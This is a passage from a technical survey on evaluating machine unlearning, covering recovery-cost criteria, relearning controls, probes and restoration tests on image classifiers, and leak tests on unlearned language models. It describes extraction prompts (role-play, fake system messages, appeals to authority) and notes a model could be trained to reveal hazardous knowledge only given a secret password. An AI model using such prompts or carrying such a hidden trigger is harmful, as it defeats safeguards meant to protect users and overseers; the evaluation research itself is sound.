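Such experiments usually compare outputs. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls a match in the final activations alone "weak unlearning" and warns that it guarantees nothing about the internal parameters. The student model that Lee and colleagues initialized with the bilingual model's weights would pass such a comparison, even though it quickly relearned Korean.

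Comparing weights has a different flaw. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which training sets to the average of the data. The datasets {1, 3} and {0, 4} both give a weight of 2, so someone who sees only the weight can't tell which dataset produced it. The paper concludes that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a developer has to supply evidence that they carried it out.

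Checking against a retrained model is also open to abuse. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) notes that this model is often unknown or impossible to audit, so a dishonest developer could in principle produce outputs that pass the comparison without deleting anything. It proposes a criterion based only on observable outputs, which is easier to check but would hardly have distinguished Lee's two students.

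#### When the retrained model still has the knowledge

Even exact unlearning may not stop a model from knowing something, because the model can learn it from the data that remain. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of them.

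The researchers found near-duplicates in the remaining data for every such passage they looked up. A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target passage, cut the share to about 1%. Most of what was left followed a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. So these results mainly show that a developer can easily define the forget set too narrowly.

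*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a harder case, in which no document contains the fact. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on 25,225 statements about five places with code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each statement gave a distance or compass direction to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then often name the real city or its country, and say what people eat there.

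A developer who wanted to delete every document that identifies City 50337 as Paris would find none. Because the forget set would be empty, the unchanged model would meet the definition of exact unlearning and still have the fact. Models made this kind of inference unreliably in these experiments, especially smaller models, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the two were compared.

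Widening the forget set until nothing can be inferred can damage the model. Bogen and colleagues consider removing Spiderman from an image generator. Deleting the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes in the training data. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would probably work, but it would ruin the generator. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator that can produce pictures of Mickey Mouse on request even though its training data showed him only in personal photographs.

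Yoon and colleagues reply that this is not a failure of unlearning. If the remaining data contain the information, a retrained model can legitimately use it, and so can an unlearned one. That is a good answer for a company handling a deletion request, but it doesn't help a developer worried about virology knowledge, which is equally dangerous whichever documents it came from.

### Cost of recovery

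The fourth criterion requires a recovery method, a target level of performance, and a resource to measure, such as training steps, examples or dollars. Let *C*(*M*) be the least amount of that resource the method needs to bring model *M* up to the target. The ability counts as removed if *C*(altered model) ≥ *C*(reference model).

This criterion handles two of the cases above better. An untrained network passes, even though a probe can find band-aids in it, because it is no easier to teach than any other untrained network. Lee's student fails because it relearns quickly. But the criterion still has the problem of inferred knowledge. If the reference model has already inferred the fact, it needs no training to recover it, so every altered model passes.

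The main difficulty is that whether a feature counts as removed depends on how one tries to recover it. In the example of the silent unit with a bias of −7, someone who knows where to look can restore the shortcut by changing one number. Further training may never restore the unit, because a ReLU that outputs zero for every photograph also passes back a gradient of zero. The unit's weights and bias then stay the same unless changes in earlier layers push the ReLU's input above zero. Someone who tested only for relearning might therefore conclude that the shortcut had been removed.

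Language models can give similarly mixed results. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a 6-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning. Adversarial prompts, examples placed in the prompt, and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to recover the information. These failures don't establish a minimum amount of further training needed to recover it. The paper tests recovery by further training separately.

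The result also depends on how much retraining the test allows. Suppose an altered model reaches 60% accuracy after 100 steps of relearning and a reference model reaches 30%, but both reach 80% after 5,000 steps. Only the comparison at 100 steps reveals the leftover knowledge. The tester's skill matters as well. Deeb and Roger overcame a technique designed to resist fine-tuning by trying many learning rates and training lengths. A developer who reports that recovery takes a lot of retraining therefore has to report how hard anyone tried to do it with less.

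### The argument from recovery

Many papers infer from a successful recovery that a method only suppressed its target. Written out, the argument is:

1. The ability came back after a small intervention.
2. A model without the ability would not have regained it so cheaply.
3. Therefore, the method never removed the ability.

The first premise is an observation, but the second is a prediction about a different model, and papers often don't test that prediction. Deeb and Roger say the main problem with measuring relearning time is the lack of a reliable baseline.

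The prediction can be badly wrong. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested recovery attacks on image classifiers that had lost one class, repeating the test for ten classes. Its control models, retrained without the class, scored 0% on it before the attack. One attack raised their accuracy on the missing class to between 39% and 86%, with an average of 69.9%. On models that had learned the class and then lost it through fine-tuning, the same attack reached an average of only 59.4%. The attack can therefore produce this much accuracy in a network that never learned the class, so the result for the fine-tuned models does not by itself show that they still contained it.

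Some attacks supply the answer they are meant to recover from the model. Ren and colleagues describe one that adds a vector to the model's input and adjusts the vector until the model produces the correct text, which the attacker must already have. Researchers who examined the method found that it can also make a model produce information it was never trained on, and concluded that it can't reliably audit unlearning.

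How strongly a recovery suggests hidden knowledge depends on how often the control also recovers. Suppose 90% of models that hide an ability show it in a certain test. If 10% of models that never had the ability also show it, a recovery multiplies the odds of hidden knowledge by nine, but if 70% do, it multiplies them by only about 1.3.

*UNO* (2025) ran such a control on image generators. It retrained models without the target images, gave them and the unlearned models the same 50 relearning updates, and counted how many generated pictures belonged to the forgotten class. Every unlearned model regained more than the retrained one on celebrity portraits, which is evidence of leftover traces, but less on handwritten digits. The control evidently has to be run separately on each dataset.

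When retraining takes too much compute, careful test design can replace part of the control. Deeb and Roger randomly divide the forgotten facts into two groups, train the model on the first group, and test it on the second. They choose independent facts, so training on the first group should teach the model nothing about the second. If accuracy on the second group rises, the training must have undone whatever was blocking the answers.

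The assumption of independence was tested with four-option multiple-choice questions about invented people with random birth years. A model that had never been taught any of these birth years was trained on the first group and then scored at most 31.2% on the second, where guessing gives 25%. That maximum comes from a search over several settings, and with so few questions, some of the excess over 25% is probably luck. A much higher score from an unlearned model would support the second premise.

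A failure to recover an ability shows only that the methods tried so far were not enough at the effort spent on them, not that the ability is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that their own test would fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because training on some facts would leave the others hidden. A developer could also train a model to recall its hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password. Every other attempt at recovery might then fail, while anyone with the password could recover everything by including it in the prompt.

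### The dispute over "unlearning"

Researchers use "unlearning" for methods that aim to meet any of these four criteria. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for equivalence to retraining, exact or approximate, with a precisely specified forget set. They would call other methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, depending on the aim.

Their best argument is that a model can learn abilities that extend beyond its training examples. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning produced by a rival's model, and later has to undo this. The model could refuse every question in the stolen dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. It would pass a test that checks only whether it stays silent, but comparing it with a model trained without the dataset would reveal the remaining advantage.

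They also point to changes in how benchmarks are scored. TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, originally scored an unlearned model by its similarity to a retrained one. Several later papers kept the questions but dropped the retrained model and counted wrong answers as forgetting. A model that refuses every question then scores higher than a retrained model that sometimes guesses right.

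Ren and colleagues include suppression under "unlearning" and treat it as a legitimate aim. They argue that in practice it may be enough for a model not to reproduce the material under expected conditions of use, and that a developer may even prefer suppression if it meets the need. No theory currently guarantees removal from a language model, and attempts to remove material tend to damage other abilities. Their case is stronger for hazardous knowledge because, as Yoon and colleagues themselves observe, the WMDP benchmark doesn't correspond to any defined part of the training data. A developer trying to lower a WMDP score therefore has no forget set, which the stricter definition requires.

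The two groups disagree more about the label than about aims. Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding an answer is often sufficient, and Ren and colleagues want removal to remain a central research goal. But the survey's formal definition fits poorly with its broad use of the word. The survey defines the goal as matching the output probabilities of a retrained model, yet it includes methods that train a model to reply "I don't know", when a retrained model would often make up an answer instead.

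Bogen and colleagues keep the word but split its meaning into "targeted removal" of the effect of training data and "targeted suppression" of content in outputs. They avoid the established term "exact unlearning" because readers might think it means a method can perfectly unlearn anything. Yoon and colleagues would accept such qualifiers if each came with a stated guarantee and a matching test. Qualifying the word in this way seems the most workable solution, because it is too widely used to withdraw.

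For safety, the choice of aim also depends on what a developer can verify. Deeb and Roger concede that making dangerous information hard enough to reach could be sufficient in principle. But they object that nobody can try every prompt, so developers tend to overestimate how reliably a suppressed model will withhold the information. Removing it from the weights would also protect against prompts that no one has thought of.

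Another option is to treat removal as a matter of degree. All four criteria can yield numbers: the probability of the forgotten answer, bits of usable information, distance from the retrained model, or the steps needed for relearning. In Lee and colleagues' UNDO, for example, no particular amount of noise turns suppression into removal. The Llama model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited regained only part of its lost knowledge, so neither "suppression" nor "removal" describes the whole result.

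The numbers don't form a single scale, however. A model can be very close to a retrained one in its outputs but far from it in how easily the feature can be recovered, as Lee's student model was. A measure of degree also won't satisfy every requirement. Bogen and colleagues expect that if a law explicitly required removing an item of training data, a method that couldn't guarantee removal would probably not comply, however little of the item's influence remained.

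## Tests that look inside the network

Some tests read or change a network's activations instead of judging the network by its outputs. Most of them use image classifiers that have been made to forget one class, because the images already have labels and a small classifier takes little compute to retrain without that class.

### Decoding the lost class

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues tested whether a network's hidden layers still carry the information needed to recognise a class that the network no longer predicts. They applied an unlearning method to a trained classifier and froze every layer except the last. They then trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on the full training set, including labelled photographs of the unlearned class.

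They compared six methods:

- Random-label trains the network on the unwanted photographs with random labels.
- SalUn does much the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those photographs.
- UNSIR damages the relevant weights with specially made noise and then repairs the rest.
- SCRUB trains the network to move away from its original outputs on the unwanted class and stay close to them on the others.
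- NegGrad+ raises the training loss on the unwanted class and keeps it low on the others.
- SVD projects activations away from the directions typical of the class.

The table gives accuracy on the lost class for a ResNet18. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

| Network | Output, CIFAR-10 (%) | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 (%) | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
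| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Random-label | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 77.8 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 73.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 | 67.0 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly hide the class from the old last layer. The evidence is good for Random-label and SalUn on CIFAR-10, where the probe came close to the original network's accuracy and scored about 15 points higher than on a network retrained without the class. For SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD, the probe scored lower than on the retrained network, so these results are not evidence that knowledge of the class remained. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored higher on the retrained network than on the original or any network treated with the six methods.

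Gao and colleagues attribute the retrained network's high scores to transfer, meaning that features learned from other classes also help identify the missing one. Transfer alone doesn't explain why the retrained network beat the original on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that training groups photographs of the familiar classes into tight clusters and leaves unfamiliar ones scattered between them. The probe can then assign the space between clusters to the missing class.

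The result also depends on the classifier used to read the activations. When Gao and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 photograph to the class with the nearest average activation, the retrained network scored only 47.1%. SCRUB scored 55.3% and NegGrad+ 52.0%, so both were now above the retrained network.

Reference scores don't carry over between studies either. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) also trained linear probes on a ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, but with different training settings. Their probe scored 98.2% on the original network and 45.1% on a retrained one, compared with 77.4% in Gao's study. It scored 46.0% after SCRUB, almost the same as after retraining. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) accordingly defines its "forgetting gap" relative to a retrained baseline.

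Yong and colleagues then compared the activations more broadly, using ten retrained networks. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, is 1 if two networks arrange the same photographs in the same pattern, ignoring rotation and overall scale. On the lost class, the retrained networks averaged 0.800 with one another. SCRUB, which had matched retraining on the probe, averaged 0.517 with them, lower than the original network's 0.580.

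A low score on this measure means that the network differs from a retrained one, but not necessarily because it retains a trace of the class it was meant to forget. UNSIR scored 0.017, but the network's accuracy on the classes it was meant to keep had fallen to 27.6%, so the method had damaged the network generally.

#### How the last layer hides a class

Gao and colleagues explain the hiding through neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The activations of each class gather around their average *μ*, and the last layer's weights *w* for that class point in the same direction as *μ*. A photograph with activation vector *h* gets a class score of *w* · *h*, so photographs of that class score highly.

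If the class averages stay fixed, the best solution under NegGrad, a simpler form of NegGrad+, is provably *w* = −(1 − *γ*)*μ* for the lost class, with *γ* between 0 and 1. These weights point away from the class average, so a typical photograph of the class gets a negative score even though its activations have not changed.

In one experiment, each method could update only the last layer. Random-label still reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class it was meant to forget to zero. Its accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when it could change the whole network. The last-layer version therefore did slightly better on the usual output test, even though it left every feature detector unchanged.

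Their remedy ties each class's last-layer weights to its average activation, so that training can't turn the weights away from that activation. With this constraint, UNSIR lowered the CIFAR-10 probe score to 31.2%, far below the retrained network's 77.4%, which means the network separated the class less well than one that had never learned it. This may suit a developer who wants as little as possible to remain, but it does not meet the criterion of equivalence to retraining. The network's output was also still correct for the class 12.9% of the time.

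### Mapping activations back

The probes above need labelled photographs of the lost class. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, designed a test that does not. They use a calibration set that contains none of the forgotten data and record the activations just before the last layer in both the altered and the original network. They then fit a matrix *M* that turns the altered activations into the original ones as closely as possible:

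*M h*ᵤₙₗ ≈ *h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰.

Here *h*ᵤₙₗ comes from the altered network and *h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰 from the original. Applying the map *M* to a forgotten photograph's activations and classifying the result shows whether *M* restores the lost answer.

Jung and colleagues tested 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The map restored accuracy on the forgotten data to within 5–15% of the original network's. They conclude that the methods apply a reversible linear distortion that hides the features from one particular last layer.

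Suppose unlearning swaps the values of two units for every photograph. A calibration set of cats and trucks is enough to reveal the swap, and undoing it also corrects the activations for frogs. If unlearning instead changed only a direction along which cats and trucks never vary, the calibration pictures would not show how to reverse the change, so the test can miss a feature that is still present.

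The test can also appear to find a feature that unlearning removed, because the original network supplies the targets for *M* and features learned from other classes may already separate the missing class. As with relearning, recovery is evidence of a trace only if it exceeds the recovery from a retrained network.

Jung and colleagues propose a method that passes their test by shrinking the activations of forgotten photographs toward zero. A linear map sends zero to zero, so *M* receives almost no signal. But to shrink only those activations, the earlier layers must still distinguish the forgotten photographs from the others. If the forget set is a whole class, a nonlinear probe could identify it by measuring the length of the activation vector, which would be unusually small.

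### Restoring features from the original network

A restoration test changes the activations and observes whether the lost output returns. *Suppression or Deletion* does this with a vision transformer that its researchers first trained to classify CIFAR-10. To test whether an altered copy has lost the class "bird", they proceed as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one layer.
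2. Select the 20 code entries that best indicate a bird. A good entry is active on most birds and on little else.
3. Run a bird photograph through the original and altered networks, and encode both sets of activations.
4. Replace each selected entry *h*ᵤₙₗ in the altered network's code with *h*ᵤₙₗ + *α*(*h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰 − *h*ᵤₙₗ), where *α* = 10.
5. Decode the result, pass it through the rest of the altered network, and check whether the output is "bird".

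Deleting the selected entries lowered the original network's accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

The study covers twelve methods, including retraining. The next table gives accuracy on birds for seven of them, before restoration and after restoration at three layers. L1-Sparse pushes most weights toward zero during unlearning. CF-K fine-tunes the last *k* layers on the remaining data, while EU-K retrains those layers from scratch.

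| Method | Before (%) | Layer 8 (%) | Layer 9 (%) | Layer 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without birds | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Random-label | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| L1-Sparse | 0.0 | 97.6 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Suppression or Deletion* interprets high restored accuracy as a sign of suppression and EU-K's scores of zero as a sign of deletion. The retrained network makes the first interpretation doubtful, because it had no birds in its CIFAR-10 training data, yet restoration raised its accuracy on birds from zero to 99.6%. The 100% scores for Random-label and SCRUB therefore barely distinguish these methods from retraining.

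The researchers attribute the retrained network's result to pretraining. Both the original and the retrained network started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a large photo collection that includes many kinds of bird. Retraining on the other nine classes could have left a bird detector from pretraining in place. If so, the retrained network is a poor reference for a model never trained on birds.

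Another explanation is that the test supplies the signal it is meant to find. Step 4 copies the output of the original network's working bird detector into the altered network. A restored answer shows that the altered network's later layers respond to the copied signal, but not that the altered network can still produce the signal itself.

The large value of *α* makes this problem worse. Suppose an entry is 2 in the original network and 1.5 in the altered one. With *α* = 1, the test would set the entry to 2, its original value, but with *α* = 10 it sets the entry to 6.5. A signal this far outside the normal range could produce the answer "bird" even if the later layers would ignore a signal of normal strength.

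Pretraining also doesn't fully explain the result. It could supply a bird detector, but the retrained network was never trained on a CIFAR-10 photograph labelled "bird", so nothing in that training rewarded a link from the detector to the "bird" output. The training did keep this output low for the other nine classes, so an injected signal unlike any of them might leave "bird" with the highest score by default.

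Researchers could separate the two explanations by pretraining a network on photographs without birds, then using it as the starting point for both the original and the retrained classifier. If restoration still produced nearly 100% accuracy on birds, pretraining could not be the reason.

### Why EU-K scored zero

*Suppression or Deletion* defines deletion as the complete removal of class-specific representations from all layers. EU-K, which Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) designed in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, does not attempt this. It freezes every layer before the last *k*, so any bird detector in the frozen layers remains.

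The restoration formula can't detect such an intact detector. With *α* = 10, it is equivalent to

10*h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰 − 9*h*ᵤₙₗ.

If the layers up to the tested one are frozen, *h*ᵤₙₗ equals *h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰, so the result is *h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰. The test then adds nothing, and accuracy stays at zero however well the network detects birds. CF-K also freezes the early layers, and its low scores at layers 8 and 9 fit this explanation.

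If the reset began before the tested layer, the injected signal enters layers that trained from random weights on data without birds. Nothing in that training would teach them to treat the original network's bird direction as "bird". A score of zero would therefore show that EU-K had replaced the layers that used this direction, but would give no information about the frozen detector.

Goel and colleagues' experiments suggest that frozen layers can retain information about deleted data. They swapped the labels of some cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer network on the altered data, and then unlearned the mislabelled photographs. Resetting only the last layer left much of the confusion between cats and dogs, and resetting more layers removed more of it. When they unlearned a whole class instead, resetting the last layer was enough to match a retrained network on their measures.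 The usual test, in which a whole class is unlearned, therefore missed information that the label-swapping test detected.

### A network with known features

In a large image classifier, researchers have to estimate which directions represent birds. Samanta and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by setting the directions themselves. Their small network is meant to reproduce its sixteen inputs from four hidden units. Each input is a feature that is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. In the main experiments, features A and B point in opposite directions, and the goal is to make the network stop reproducing B while it continues to reproduce A.

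#### The cost of separating overlapping features

In one comparison, deleting the direction that A and B share raised the mean squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044. Training the output layer to suppress B left the error for A at 0.020.

When two directions overlap only partly, a linear edit can delete one feature and preserve the other, but at a cost. Let *u* and *v* be unit vectors for A and B, and let *ρ* be the cosine of the angle between them. The edit is a matrix *P* with *Pu* = *u* and *Pv* = 0. Write A's direction as a part along B and a part at right angles to it:

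*u* = *ρv* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *s*,

where *s* is a unit vector at right angles to *v*. Applying *P* to both sides removes the part along *v* and leaves *u* = √(1 − *ρ*²) *Ps*. The edit therefore turns *s*, which has length 1, into a vector of length

1/√(1 − *ρ*²).

This is the smallest maximum amplification that any such edit can have. At *ρ* = 0.9, it is 1/√0.19, or about 2.29. Only 44% of A's length lies outside B's direction, and the edit has to rebuild all of A from that part. Noise and other features along *s* grow by the same factor. At *ρ* = 0.99, the factor is about 7.1, and when the two features lie on the same axis, no linear edit can separate them.

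The limit applies only to linear edits that preserve A exactly. It helps explain why training may suppress an overlapping feature at the output instead of removing it.

#### Restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues froze the first layer and trained the output layer to suppress B in 100 networks. They then tried two ways to bring B back. One restored the bias of B's output unit to a value saved before suppression. The other replaced that unit's ReLU with an absolute value, which turns negative sums into positive outputs.

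They measured detection by AUROC, a ranking score on which guessing gets 0.5. He and colleagues used the same score to test LEACE. The table also lists the mean squared error of B's output.

| Network state | AUROC for B | Error with B present | Error with B absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.0000 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.9119 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.0014 |

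The two interventions look almost equally successful on inputs that contain B, but on inputs without B, the absolute value produces large false outputs and ranks inputs worse than random guessing.

Suppose the bias is −2, B adds 1 to the sum and A subtracts 1. The sum is then −1 for B alone, −2 for an empty input and −3 for A alone. The ReLU turns all three into zero. Raising the bias to 0 gives sums of 1, 0 and −1, so only B produces a nonzero output. Taking absolute values of the original sums instead gives 1, 2 and 3, so the output meant to indicate B is largest for A alone.

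Restoring the bias worked because the network still ranked most inputs correctly before the ReLU. Changing the bias only moves the cutoff, so it couldn't have corrected the ranking. The recovery was incomplete, since the restored networks detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B when the threshold was set for about 1% false alarms.

If restoring the bias had failed to recover B, B could still have been present. In networks with an extra trainable layer before the output, detection was 0.787 before suppression and 0.538 after the researchers restored the bias. Restoring the output unit's weights as well raised it to 0.688. In another version, they replaced the output ReLU with GELU, which doesn't cut off every negative value. Suppression made B's output very small, but AUROC barely fell, from 0.853 to 0.851. Rescaling that output alone would have made B visible again.

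#### Training only the other outputs

In these experiments, the frozen first layer guaranteed that B's detector survived. Samanta and colleagues next unfroze that layer in 30 suppressed networks and trained only the other fifteen outputs. Although this training did not penalize B's output, the length of the vector that B writes into the hidden units fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, and a linear probe's AUROC for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508.

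B shrank because it was interfering with the other outputs. The features occur independently, so B's presence says nothing about the others, but its overlap with them adds error. If the rest of the network stays fixed and each output responds linearly to B, the training loss is

*L*(*v*) = *L*(0) + (*σ*²/*n*) *v*ᵀ*Hv*.

Here *v* is the vector that B writes, *σ*² is the variance of B's strength, *n* is the number of outputs, and *H* measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. The last term is never negative, so training shrinks *v* in every direction that affects the other outputs.

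As a control, the researchers repeated the training with B always absent from the inputs. B's vector then kept its length of 0.2, but the linear probe's score still fell to 0.702, because the other features' directions had changed. B's presence during the original training therefore accounted for the shrinking of its vector and for the rest of the fall in the probe's score.

The network kept a trace of B after suppression. A linear probe scored 0.508 and did not detect it, but a probe made of decision trees, which can combine many thresholds, scored 0.718, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the hidden units lowered the tree probe's score to 0.506, so the trace was faint.

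The same training might not weaken a band-aid feature in a skin classifier, because band-aids help to predict the diagnosis in the ISIC archive.

### Controls for a sound test

Inputs without the feature are an essential control. The absolute-value experiment shows why a test should measure whether the restored output distinguishes inputs with the feature from inputs without it. The code published with *Suppression or Deletion* restores features only in photographs of the target class and leaves other photographs unchanged.

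Running the same formula on truck photographs would be too lenient a control, because the original network's bird entries should already be near zero for them. A stricter control would add the change computed for a bird photograph to the network's activations for a truck photograph. If the network then classified the truck as a bird, the added change would be enough to produce that answer without a bird in the picture.

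A test also needs reference models that never learned the feature. Several are better than one, because networks trained on the same data differ by chance. Yong and colleagues set a range of normal variation from the differences among their ten retrained networks. They treat a result outside this range as evidence of a mismatch, but not a result inside it as proof of forgetting. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) test models on slightly altered photographs and count a correct answer as residual knowledge only when a retrained model gets the same photograph wrong. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes a model trained without the forget set in a restoration test for language models.

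Steering random features shows whether any disturbance of similar size has the same effect. For the bird test, a developer could choose 20 unrelated code entries and change them by the same amounts. They could also inject the entries for trucks while the network processes bird photographs. If the answer became "truck", the later layers would be responding to whatever class the test supplied.

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, combined random directions with a reference model. They tested whether image classifiers could resume using an artifact, such as the background in Waterbirds. Their method amplifies a signal already present in the altered network, so it doesn't import one from the original. Within each class, they find the direction *u* that separates photographs with different artifacts, then replace a photograph's activations *h* with

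*h* + 2*u*(*u* · (*h* − *μ*)),

where *μ* is the class average. This triples the photograph's distance from the average along *u*. The network's own last layer then classifies the result.

On celebrity portraits, where the task was to predict hair colour and the artifact was gender, this lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 32.2 percentage points across seven correction methods. A network retrained on balanced data lost only 2.7 points. Random directions lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, and directions computed from shuffled artifact labels lowered it by 1.2.

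The random direction is a weak control. The activations have 2,048 dimensions, and photographs usually vary little along any one random direction, so tripling that variation changes little. Amplifying the direction that separates the hair colours, a harder control, lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points, so a large drop alone doesn't show that the artifact has returned. But amplifying the direction found by Lu and Ji's method also raised errors of the kind the artifact would cause by 17.6 points, compared with only 1.5 for the hair-colour direction.

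The result also depends on how much of the hair-colour direction the researchers subtract before they look for the artifact. They normally subtract half. Subtracting none raised the average accuracy loss to 38.7 points, and subtracting all reduced it to 1.9. Much of the measured effect may therefore come from overlap between the artifact and the class.

Lu and Ji also tested skin-lesion classifiers trained on images to which they had added date stamps, more often to melanomas than to other lesions. Amplifying the stamp direction lowered worst-group accuracy by 31.8 points in a network corrected by retraining its last layer, while the network retrained on balanced data remained largely stable. The new last layer evidently still responded to the stamp, which a test without amplification could have missed.

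Researchers can also check a test on models whose history they know, as Yang and Yeung (2026) did in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, using language models and invented facts. Their screening test correctly rejected all 45 models that had learned the facts and accepted 44 of 45 reference models. But it detected only 35 of 45 models in which a suppression method had hidden the facts.

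## Tests of language models trained to forget

*The WMDP Benchmark* proposed unlearning as a safeguard for models that companies run on their own servers. A user who gets past such a model's refusals, or fine-tunes it through the company's interface, should then find no hazardous knowledge to extract. This safeguard works only if unlearning removes the knowledge, because someone who can get past refusals may also be able to get past other kinds of suppression.

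To test whether a language model has forgotten facts it was trained to forget, researchers have reworded the questions, compared the probabilities of possible answers, changed individual neurons, and retrained the model on some of the facts. Rewording is the easiest test to run, but a model can pass it while still storing all the facts.

### Rewording the questions

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, put questions to unlearned models in eight styles. They used TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and first trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on all 4,000 answers. They then applied six unlearning methods. SPUL and ICUL change only the prompt and leave the weights alone. The other four fine-tune the model:

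- NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answers relative to a frozen copy of the model.
- SimNPO uses a simpler version of the same penalty.
- AltPO combines a penalty on the forgotten answers with a reward for plausible alternatives.
- RMU disrupts the model's activations on the forget set, as described earlier.

The usual measure on TOFU, Forget Quality, compares the altered model's behaviour with that of a model trained only on the authors outside the forget set. With two authors (40 questions) in the forget set, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 out of 1, and RMU scored 0.765. The two prompt-based methods fell to 0.006 or lower when the forget set grew to 20 authors, so the researchers left them out of the harder test.

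In that test, one language model wrote the prompts and revised any that failed. A second model, trained on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The table gives the percentage of the 40 questions whose answers leaked.

| Style of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
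| Text to complete | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Fake system message | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

An "unprotected base model", presumably the model before unlearning, averaged 87.5%, so the unlearned models seem to have kept most of what they had learned. But Gupta and colleagues did not run this test on a model that had never been trained on data about the two authors, even though Forget Quality already requires such a model.

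Without that model's score, the leak rates are hard to interpret. If that model leaked on 10% of the questions, NPO's 72.8% would be 81% of the way from this floor to the 87.5% ceiling, and most of the knowledge would still be accessible. If the floor were 70%, NPO's rate would be only 16% of the way to the ceiling.

The floor is probably well above zero, for three reasons. First, some answers are easy to guess. The main example of a leak in Gupta and colleagues' study is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which the name suggests. Second, the scoring model accepts some wrong answers that have the right form. The SimNPO model described this author's parents as an architect and a journalist, and the response scored 0.739 even though they were a florist and a game developer. Third, revising failed prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. If a model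 with no knowledge of the authors crossed the threshold 20% of the time, five independent attempts would give it a 67% chance of crossing it at least once.

One researcher checked ten responses without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Three of the ten came from the RMU model, which had the highest leak rate, but none of the three is clear evidence of recall. In two, the model wrongly described an author as a writer on computer programming. In the third, it suggested that an author's LGBTQ+ identity had led him to write diverse characters, which anyone could have guessed from the question.

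Other responses are hard to explain without stored knowledge. The AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, as one author's award. The NPO model reproduced a long sentence about how another author's parents had shaped his style. NPO and AltPO therefore left at least some of the facts in place, but the leak rates don't show how many.

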